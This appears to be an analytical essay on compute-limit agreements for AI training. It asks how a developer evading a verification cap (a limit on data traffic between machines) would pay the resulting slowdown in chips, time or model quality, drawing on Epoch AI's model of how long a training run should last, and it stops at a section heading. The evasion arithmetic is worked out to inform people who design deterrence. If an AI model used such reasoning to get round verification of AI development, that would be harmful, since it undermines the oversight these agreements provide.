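# Delay or compute cost: which penalty deters an AI developer that evades training limits

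## How a slowed training run can be paid for in chips, time or quality

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. The developer starts with a network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random, passes a batch of data through it, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures trends in AI, reports that the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used around 16,000 chips for around two months. That is an increase from 96 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) to roughly 23 million.

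The size of a run is its compute: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums and multiplications, that the chips carry out. Four quantities multiply to give it:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the calendar time from the start of a run to its end. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so utilization in large runs is typically 30 to 50 percent, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database. The guide estimates that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, based on about 2,500 chip-days, a peak of 125 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 0.3.

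Training compute can also be calculated by counting the operations that the model and its data require. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both this method and the hardware multiplication above. For an ordinary language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × pieces of training text. The two results have to agree. The model a developer wants determines how much compute the run must deliver, and the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the length of the run determine how much it does deliver. If utilization falls, another term has to change.

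A training run on 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and utilization is 40 percent, the run delivers about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This size is realistic, since xAI's Grok 3 reportedly trained on about 100,000 H100s (Min 2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*), and Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

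### Why anyone would limit training, and how others would check

Some experts believe that advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and the size of a training run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the model might be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore study agreements that forbid runs above some amount of compute. They use a compute threshold, though they don't consider it ideal, because compute is measurable and the science of judging models directly is still poor.

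Few would accept such a limit alone. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The version that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures. The signatories said competitive pressure is why no single company or country will slow down first. States face the same problem with higher stakes, since a state that holds back while a rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

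Verification is meant to ease that fear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. This requires inspectors to confirm that a country's declared chips are doing what the country says, and that no large stock of undeclared chips is in use. The evidence could come from security features inside the chips, measuring devices beside them, whistleblowers, staff interviews or national intelligence services.

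Inspectors would look mainly at hardware because nobody can yet reliably establish what a model is or does from its inner workings. Unlike software and data, which copy easily, chips are physical and countable, and about 90 percent of the most advanced ones come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. This makes it possible to audit how chips are used. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check parts of the record, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

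It is hard to close every loophole in this kind of bookkeeping, and shutting the chips down is rarely an option because they also have legitimate uses. Most proposals would let companies keep serving existing models to users (inference) while they stop training new ones, and the same chips do both. Designers therefore look for a physical difference between the two. The most promising one they have found is data traffic, because machines that train a model together must exchange far more data than machines that answer users separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, confirmed this difference on a small cluster. A cap on traffic between machines can make a large training run spend most of its time waiting while barely affecting the service to users.

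Such a cap slows training but does not prevent it. Any limit loose enough for legitimate work leaves some spare capacity, which a patient or rich developer could in principle use to train a poor model. The designers accept this and aim to make the run so slow, expensive or ineffective that nobody would think it worth starting.

### The penalty factor

How expensive is a matter of one ratio. The penalty factor, k, is the number of chip-hours a run needs under the limit divided by the number it would need without one, for the same model and the same data:

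k = chip-hours with the limit ÷ chip-hours without the limit

Lucid Computing, which develops verification hardware, gives the closest published definition of the ratio in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Its engineers add that the ratio is equivalently the slowdown with the same number of chips or the multiple of chips needed to finish in the same time.

With k = 3, the example run needs 648 million chip-hours instead of 216 million, as if utilization had fallen from 40 percent to about 13 percent. Three is a modest value that keeps the arithmetic easy, and Lucid Computing's estimates for its own design are far higher. Those estimates also vary with model size and training method, so k depends on both the limit and the run.

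The factor of three also helps the people who keep track of chip use. An evader, meaning a developer that breaks the training rules and tries not to be found out, now needs three times as many unexplained chip-hours to train the same model. Records too imprecise to rule out a run of 216 million chip-hours may be precise enough to rule out one of 648 million.

### Chips, time or quality

An evader who goes ahead anyway has to absorb k somewhere. Let n be the multiple of chips relative to the original plan, t the multiple of wall-clock time, and q the fraction of the planned compute that the run finally delivers. Then

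n × t = k × q

and every way of paying is a solution of this equation. Three solutions put the whole burden on one term. The evader can take k times the chips for the same time, or keep the same chips for k times as long, or leave chips and time alone and accept 1/k of the compute, and so a weaker model. Mixtures are just as valid.

| How the evader pays (k = 3) | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Compute delivered |
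|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100,000 | 90 | 216 million | all |
| In chips | 300,000 | 90 | 648 million | all |
| In time | 100,000 | 270 | 648 million | all |
| In quality | 100,000 | 90 | 216 million | one third |
| Chips and time | 150,000 | 180 | 648 million | all |
| A little of each | 150,000 | 120 | 432 million | two thirds |

Using more chips to offset the slowdown takes the same number of chip-hours as training for longer. At a constant hourly rent, both cost the same, so if one deters more than the other, the reason must be something other than compute cost. If the evader instead accepts a lower-quality model, it spends only what it had planned to spend.

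### Why chips cannot be added without limit

The equation treats chips and days as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Each training step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the steps cannot run in parallel. Extra chips can, however, process a larger batch of data in each step, which reduces the number of steps the run needs.

Enlarging the batch works up to a point called the critical batch size, beyond which the model learns less from each piece of data. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) located this point in two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, by restarting training from saved stages with larger and larger batches until the model's error began to rise. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off near 4,096 documents, or some 17 million tokens (word fragments).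 By enlarging the batch as training went on, they brought the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. This gain is available only once, and a developer who already trains near the critical size has little left to gain.

More chips can also share the work of a single step so that it finishes sooner, but the returns are poor. In Min's simulation of H100 clusters, eight times the chips trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 2.7 times faster. The gain for an extrapolated 70-billion-parameter model was 3.75 times, and splitting the model across still more chips brought no further speedup. Those runs would use about 3 times and 2.1 times as many chip-hours, respectively. Min offers these figures as illustrations, not measurements, but they clearly show speed lagging behind the number of chips. An evader who insists on finishing in 90 days may therefore need more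 than 300,000 chips.

Network latency, the delay before one chip's message reaches another, sets a minimum length for each training step, which Epoch AI derived in 2024. For a model with 120 layers, four exchanges per layer in each step, and at least 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds however many chips are used. With batches of 4 million tokens and three months to train, no run could exceed about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Training becomes inefficient well before that, at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. The example run is about 65 times smaller than this second ceiling, so on an ordinary network it could spread over more chips without trouble. A limit that throttles the network would lower both ceilings.

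Chip supply matters less than it once did, at least for the richest developers. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to the November 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and 300,000 chips would be a fifth of that. A developer short of chips may be unable to get that many.

### What the other two payments buy

Adding days has no comparable limit. As long as the model fits in the chips' memory, a developer can train it for longer, and developers have increasingly done so. Epoch AI found that among leading models since 2018, training time grew about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the number of chips and 1.4-fold for the speed of each chip. Yet by late 2024 runs rarely exceeded six months, because hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime. Epoch AI has since modelled the longest sensible run. At 270 days, the example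 run would last about nine months.

One can roughly estimate how much worse a model will be if it is trained with a third of the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. They measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the horizon followed a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, so cutting compute to a third shortens the horizon by about the same proportion wherever one starts. The evidence comes from only two families, however. The line also flattens somewhat at the top, so the same cut may shorten the horizon less there.

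Delay and lost quality can both be measured as time behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model trained with a third of the compute is about eight months behind. If the evader instead takes three times as long over a 90-day run (k = 3), it finishes 180 days late, or about six months, so delay is the milder penalty. But delay grows in proportion to k − 1, while the compute lag grows only with the logarithm of k. For a 90-day run, the two are equal, at about a year, when k is 5. Above that, the evader falls less far behind by settling for a weaker model than by waiting for the full one.

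Sometimes a weaker model is of no use to the evader. If a treaty let everyone train openly up to 10^26 FLOP, the example run, cut to a third of its compute, would use about the permitted amount, and the evader would have taken the risk of breaking the treaty for nothing.

### What decides which payment hurts most

Whether an evader would rather lose months, money or capability depends on its circumstances, including how fast its rivals are moving. A laboratory delayed by six months may lose its lead if a competitor is close behind, but the same delay may do it little harm if everyone else has stopped.

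Chips used for a training run can't do other work at the same time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a very large run that would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them for its users and experiments. An evader that makes up for a slowdown by adding chips gives up the income from their other uses all at once, while one that accepts a longer run gives it up over a longer period, during which the value of a chip-hour may rise or fall.

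The evader also risks discovery. Tripling the length of a run gives inspectors three times as many days to find it, while tripling the number of chips gives them more hardware to find. How much discovery hurts the evader depends on whether anyone can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two powers in which the agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance, and every month that an illicit run takes adds to that time.

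## Epoch AI's model of how long a training run should last

A developer that runs the same chips for longer gets more compute from them, but it finishes later, when its rivals have faster chips, better algorithms and usually more money. Eventually the frontier advances more in a month than the run does. In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated when this happens. They had ordinary developers in mind, but an evader whose training takes longer because of a technical limit faces the same trade-off.

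### Why the best length is 1/g

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best model it can train by date T. It buys all the chips on the day the training run starts and uses them until T. If it starts later, the same money buys better chips, but they have less time to run.

Let H(t) be the compute that a dollar's worth of chips bought at time t delivers in a year. Sevilla and colleagues assume that it grows exponentially:

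H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

The growth rate g is continuous, so a quantity that doubles every year has g = ln 2 = 0.69, and one that grows tenfold has g = ln 10 = 2.30. A run that starts at S and ends at T delivers H(S) × (T − S) for each dollar. Write L for its length, T − S. Chips bought L years before the deadline are worse than those on sale at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL), so

compute per dollar = H(T) × L × e^(−gL)

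The developer has no influence on H(T). All it can do is choose the L that makes L × e^(−gL) as large as possible. The derivative of that expression is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is positive for short runs, negative for long ones, and zero when

L = 1/g

If a developer starts a training run one day earlier, the extra day adds a large fraction to a short run and a small fraction to a long one, while the chips are worse by the same fraction either way. The gain and the loss are equal when the run lasts 1/g.

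In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. This gives g = 0.281 and a best training length of 3.55 years, far longer than anyone trains. Better chips are only one benefit a developer gets from waiting.

A run slightly longer or shorter than the best length loses almost no compute. A run x times as long as the best one delivers x × e^(1−x) of the maximum compute, which is 91 percent for x = 1.5. A run of twice the best length loses 26 percent, and a run of three times the best length loses 59 percent. Stopping too early loses less compute than stopping too late by the same factor, since a run of half the best length loses only 18 percent. A developer with any further reason to hurry would therefore choose a run shorter than 1/g and lose little compute, which is why Epoch AI treats 1/g as an upper bound rather than a forecast.

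Few developers work to a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that labs whose runs are far from the best length will fall behind anyway. Their reasoning is that many labs start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive release in any given quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to that length. This is convincing for labs with similar budgets, but a lab with ten times the money of its rivals can run three times too long and still come out ahead.

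### Growing budgets, better algorithms and chips added mid-run

A developer that waits can also use better algorithms and may have a bigger budget. These improvements multiply, so their growth rates add. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate for algorithms from a measurement in computer vision, where the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.54 a year. They estimated the rate for budgets from the compute used in large training runs, which was doubling every 6.3 months (a rate of 1.31), and subtracted the part due to better chips, which left 1.03.

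| What improves while the developer waits | Chips bought | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | at the start | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | at the start | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | at the start | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | at the start | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | throughout the run | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | throughout the run | 10.2 months |

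The bottom two rows drop the assumption that the developer buys all its chips on the first day. In principle, it can save the state of the run and resume it on a larger cluster, buying more chips as its budget grows. It then has no reason to delay the start until it has a bigger budget, because it can spend the later money on the same run. Budget growth cancels out of the equation, and the best length returns to 3.6 years.

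Algorithms are harder to replace, since a developer more or less settles on its training recipe at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to the article in May 2026 and found that the best length was 10.2 months. That is shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms alone, so growing budgets still matter indirectly. When spending rises quickly, most of the compute in a run comes from chips that arrive late, so starting early adds little compute and ties the whole run to an older recipe.

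The article's headline figure, that runs will last less than 14 to 15 months, comes from the row with chips and algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues expected even this to be too high. Progress is uneven, and a developer that is unsure what next year will bring avoids committing money to a long project. Hardware also breaks. According to Meta's log of its OPT run, which used 128 machines, the company could not train for more than a day or two before a failure needed someone's attention.

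The model does not cover rented chips. A tenant pays only for the hours it uses, so its best plan is to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of the newest chips. The limits on parallel training and the supply of chips for rent restrict how many it can use at once. Still, an evader that could rent freely would respond to a technical limit mainly by using more chips, with little delay.

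### Newer growth rates make the best run shorter

In 2025, Epoch AI updated the model with median estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these give g = 1.40 and a best length of 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would shorten the best length to 8.0 months.

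This estimate doesn't account for growing budgets. Epoch AI argued that they matter less today because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a run. But in the case it worked out in May 2026, growing budgets shortened the best run even when chips could be added at any time, which weakens this argument. Using Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs and its 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, the May 2026 equation gives about 6.4 months instead of 8.6.

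If the developer can't add chips, the effect is larger. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combined chips improving 1.37-fold a year, algorithms threefold and training costs 3.5-fold, and arrived at about 4.5 months for today's unregulated race. The three rates sum to g = 2.67, or slightly more than fourteenfold growth a year. (Under a treaty that slowed everyone down, Rahman assumes far lower rates.)

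This growth rate is for effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms so that runs from different years can be compared. Two other recent publications estimate this rate or its components. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. The last column below shows L = 1/g for each estimate.

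| Estimate | What it counts | Growth per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | chips, algorithms | 4-fold | 8.6 months |
| *From AGI to ASI* (2026) | chips, algorithms, budgets | 10-fold | 5.2 months |
| Rahman | chips, algorithms, budgets | 14-fold | 4.5 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | training compute, algorithms | 10- to 30-fold | 3.5 to 5.2 months |

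The rate of algorithmic progress is the least reliable input to these calculations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, collects published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, though this also includes gains from better training data and from training after the main run. Counting only progress in chips and algorithms, the optimal run would last 4.6 months at the tenfold rate and between 3 and 12 months across the 80 percent range.

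The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the rates can simply be added together. Much of the measured progress may come from a few changes, such as the switch to the Transformer, that help large runs more than small ones. In that case, some of the gain credited to algorithms depends on developers continuing to scale up.

### How long real runs last

The largest training runs last about three months. Epoch AI lists run lengths of 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for Grok 3. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, training compute rose about 17-fold, but the length of the run barely changed.

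This is hard to reconcile with the trend that Epoch AI reported in its 2025 update. Across 38 leading language models released since 2020, training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI projected that training time would reach the model's limit around May 2027, give or take two years. But much of the rise happened early. Training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than six times as long for GPT-4 by 2023. If the largest developers have settled on three-month training runs, they won't reach the limit in 2027.

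Some developers train for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B, released in 2023, for 180 days, and LG trained EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, for 133 days. Both runs were small for their time, and EXAONE 4.0 used less than a hundredth of the compute of Grok 3. Developers with fewer chips may have less choice between using more chips and training for longer, although two examples don't establish that.

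Model size does not explain why frontier training runs last three months. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. Developers could use capacity like this to train a GPT-4-scale model in days, but they have mostly used it for bigger models and more experiments.

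If rivals' budgets count, the best length is 4.5 months, and a three-month run fits the model well, delivering 93 percent of the maximum compute. If they don't count, the best length is 8.6 months, and a lab that stopped at three months would get only 67 percent of the compute its money could have bought. A test of the model on past runs suggests that labs chose three months for some reason other than having done this calculation and found g to be high.

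### A test on 95 past runs

In 2023, students working with Epoch AI researchers on a mentorship project merged several of Epoch AI's datasets. They started with 746 training runs and dropped all but 95, mostly because developers seldom publish how long a run took. They then asked whether any run had exceeded the model's limits and whether developers choose run lengths the way the model assumes.

The longest of the 95 runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded only the tightest limit. That limit combined chips, algorithms and budgets, and was 5.4 months at the rates of the time. Epoch AI's later table has two longer runs, both of systems that learn by playing games. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 player from 2019, trained for 296 days, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 trained for 272. Both runs are slightly over the 8.6-month limit in the 2025 update but within its uncertainty range.

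The account of how developers choose fit the data poorly. The average run used a chip that had been on the market for 2.5 years, which gave the developer about half the performance per dollar it could have had. Developers would use new chips if they were trading longer runs against better chips. The trade-off also implies that longer runs go with worse chips within a given year, but this was true only in 2016, for which there were four runs. Restricting the data to runs of more than 100 hours, or of more than 10^20 FLOP, made no difference.

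The students also found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained from longer training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, so compute per dollar was bound to rise with the length of the run, as they recognised. More direct evidence came from members of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, who told the students that progress in chips and algorithms is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it.

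The model's assumptions are part of the problem. New chips appear every year or two, so a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually find the same chips on sale. A company also moves its chips to the next job when a run ends, so buying them just before the deadline is much less wasteful than the model implies. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that other work, namely experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, takes up most of the compute that developers spend on research.

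The students were more than 95 percent confident that the model does not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, but they thought its upper limits were plausible. Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the 2022 article and Epoch AI's chief executive, later replied that he still found the argument compelling as an upper bound. He expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. In practice, he wrote, developers mostly weigh how much the AI model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late.

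Developers treat even short delays as a serious setback. Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and alignment. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At Rahman's rates, the frontier's effective compute grows by about 36 percent in six weeks.

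So the model is a poor guide to how labs make decisions, but it does estimate how much a developer loses by finishing late. An evader that measures itself against the frontier suffers this loss however it chose the length of its run.

### An evader with a fixed number of chips

The calculation in this part is new; Epoch AI has not applied its model to developers that evade training limits. It uses Epoch AI's idea that a training run competes with runs that finish at the same time, but leaves out the purchase of chips.

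Take an evader that has a fixed number of chips and planned a run of length L, which would have brought it level with the frontier on the day it finished. A technical limit now multiplies the chip-hours it needs by k. The evader responds by letting the run continue for s times the planned length (s is the multiple of wall-clock time that appeared as t in the earlier equation). The run delivers s/k of the planned compute. In the extra time, (s − 1)L, the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g(s−1)L). When the evader finishes, its share of the frontier's effective compute is therefore

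share = (s/k) × e^(−g(s−1)L)

The penalty factor divides the share by k at every length, so it does not change which length is best. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 1/(gL), so the best total length, sL, is again 1/g.

A harsher limit therefore makes the evader worse off but gives it no reason to train for longer. If it had already planned a run of length 1/g, the best length without any limit, it should stop on the original date and accept 1/k of the planned compute. If it had planned a shorter run, it gains something by extending it, but only up to 1/g.

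For k = 3 and a planned length of three months, the share works out as follows.

| Length of run | Compute delivered | Share of frontier, g = 2.67 | Share of frontier, g = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (on time) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 months | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 9 months (whole plan) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

With g = 2.67, the evader's share of the frontier's effective compute peaks at 4.5 months. Running that long takes 50 percent more chip-hours than stopping on time at three months, but raises the share by only about 7 percent. Completing the full nine-month plan leaves the evader with a smaller share than stopping at three months. With g = 1.40, the nine-month run is better than the three-month run, and gives the evader half the frontier's effective compute, which is close to the most it can get.

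The reason is that a complete run that takes nine months instead of three is always six months behind, however fast the frontier moves, while the lag of a run with a third of the compute depends on how long the frontier takes to grow threefold. That takes 4.9 months at g = 2.67 and 9.4 months at g = 1.40.

The earlier comparison, in which delay was the milder penalty for any k below 5, counted only raw compute. If better algorithms also count, the frontier moves faster, so the same shortfall amounts to fewer months. For a three-month run, training to completion beats stopping on time only if k is below about 2.1 at g = 2.67, or below about 6.2 at g = 1.40.

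When the penalty is large, an evader that completes its whole planned run ends up far behind the frontier at either rate. With k = 10, the run would take 30 months, and the finished model would have 4 percent of the frontier's effective compute at g = 1.40 and 0.25 percent at g = 2.67. If the evader stopped at the best length instead, its model would have 15 percent at the lower rate and 11 percent at the higher.

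The same formula can convert a delay into an equivalent amount of compute. An evader that finishes a month late needs about 25 percent more compute to reach the same position relative to the frontier if g = 2.67, and about 12 percent more if g = 1.40. A six-month delay is as bad as losing nearly three quarters of the compute at the higher rate, and half of it at the lower one.

### Whether rivals' growing budgets count

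For k = 3 and a three-month plan, the complete run finishes six months late. If the frontier grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold (the square root of nine) in those six months, so the delay sets the developer back exactly as much as stopping on time with a third of the compute. Stopping on time is better if the frontier grows faster than ninefold a year, and completing the run is better if it grows more slowly.

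In the table of growth rates, every estimate that includes rivals' spending is above nine, though the one from *From AGI to ASI* is only just above it. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, which excludes spending, is about four. The choice between a late model and a weak one therefore seems to depend on whether g should include the growth in rivals' budgets.

Budgets matter to an evader whose chips are fixed, as long as the race is open. Epoch AI left them out of its model because a developer can add new chips to a run as it buys them. This evader can't, so it has to consider how much compute its rivals will have when it finishes. They can still add chips, and they get more compute from bigger budgets as much as from better chips.

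Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also covers serving users, so it can grow without training runs getting larger. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* treats this as an exception, because companies kept building data centres and could return to larger runs.

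Growth could nevertheless slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute in frontier training runs, and training can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. If growth in training compute slowed to the same 2.5-fold and algorithms kept improving threefold, the frontier would grow 7.5-fold a year, just under the dividing line. The evader would then do best with a run of about six months, and even the complete nine-month run would be slightly better than stopping on time.

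If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the newsletter essay's best guess, chips and algorithms together improve 13.5-fold a year, and stopping on time beats the complete run whether or not budgets count towards g. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters at least as much as the question about budgets. The evidence suggests that g is above the dividing line for an open race in 2026, but a marked slowdown in both spending and algorithmic progress would put it below.

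### What the calculation assumes

The evader in this calculation keeps its original training recipe to the end. Real developers may change methods partway through. The EleutherAI members told the students that a run can last longer when developers adopt an unexpected new technique during it. An evader that could adopt its rivals' improvements as they appeared would lose less by continuing the run.

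The formula also assumes that the frontier advances smoothly. In reality, new models arrive every few months, so an evader that is a few weeks late may lose nothing or may be overtaken by a whole generation of models. The formula gives an average over such cases.

The assumption that the evader aims to be close to the frontier matters more. An evader that needs a model of a certain ability, whatever others have by then, bears the whole penalty in time or chips. If everyone else has stopped, g is close to zero and, under the formula, completing the run is the better choice.

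Finally, the formula puts no price on chip-hours and none on the risk of discovery, and both count against the longer run.

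## What AI chips lose or earn during a longer run

An evader that trains for nine months instead of three uses its chips for another six. At 2026 prices, only the rent it could have earned by leasing them to someone else adds much to the cost of waiting. That cost is easy to misjudge because people use "depreciation" for this lost rent and for three other things: chips breaking, owners spreading the purchase price over several years in their accounts, and market value falling as better chips arrive.

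### Chips stop often but rarely need replacing

The best-known figures on training failures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports that the training of Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days. Some stops were planned for maintenance, but 419 were unexpected, and about 78 percent of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Meta attributed 148 stops in a job on 16,384 H100s to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory, or about nine stops a year for every hundred chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) describes how these counts became a widely repeated failure rate. But Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and most memory errors need only a restart.

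Chip replacements are much rarer than errors. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They counted 14,821 critical errors in 895 days on its 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, and 1,821 in 146 days on its 608 H100s. Over those periods, the staff replaced four A100s and two H100s, or 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the H100s a year. Replacements are so much rarer partly because these chips have spare memory. When a row of memory fails, the chip switches to a spare row at its next reset and can then be used again.

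Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, and a training run would work them harder. With only two replacements to go on, the true rate for H100s could be anywhere between 0.1 and 3 percent a year. Zeoli cites a larger and busier fleet, the 27,756 V100s (an even older chip) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them ever had a double-bit memory error, a kind the chip can't correct.

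At a loss rate of 0.82 percent a year, an evader with 100,000 H100s would lose about 400 of them in the additional 180 days. Zeoli puts the price of an H100 bought in 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, so replacing the lost chips would cost about $16 million. Even at 3 percent a year, replacements would cost about $60 million.

Interruptions can cause larger losses than replacing failed chips, and they hurt an evader that adds chips more than one that waits. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on about 32,000 chips; the Llama 3 figures work out to about 3.8. At the 2.3 rate, with eight chips to a server, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 29 times a day, and one on 300,000 chips about 86 times. Over the whole run, with k = 3, both would stop about 7,800 times,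 but a single fault can halt every chip in the job. If each restart took five minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 10 percent of its time and the larger one 30 percent, unless the developer used methods that keep healthy machines working.

### The dispute over accounting lives

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price as an expense over the years it expects to use the chip. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its expected life is four years, or $5,000 a year if it is eight. The large AI companies generally assume five or six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

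Critics think companies depreciate AI chips over too many years. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that the chips are useful for one to three years. The physical part of the argument relies on an unnamed Google architect's estimate that a heavily used chip lasts one to two years, or three at most. The economic part is that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips respond to users four to five times faster than the H100. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

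The physical argument looks weak next to the records of Delta and Oak Ridge. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has also said that its own AI chips still run at full utilization after seven or eight years, and Google Cloud kept renting out Nvidia's P100 for nine years. The economic argument is harder to dismiss. Nvidia replies that older chips still find buyers because they move on to less demanding work as they age. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, adds that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

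Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that neither reply settles the accounting question. In November 2026, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet from public data to see how much an outsider could learn. Meta suited the exercise because it has published more about its chip numbers than its rivals and does not rent out computing power. Rajgopal concludes that old chips can still work even when the company has spread their cost over too many years, or when they never earn back what they cost to finance. Investors therefore need separate evidence on each point.

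An evader can mostly ignore this dispute, because the company records the same depreciation whether the chips train a forbidden model, serve customers or sit idle. For 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, six months of depreciation is about $330 million if the company assumes a six-year life, and twice that if it assumes three years. The evader's choice affects only the income it forgoes from other uses of the chips and what the chips are worth afterwards.

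### Rents fell until late 2025, then rose

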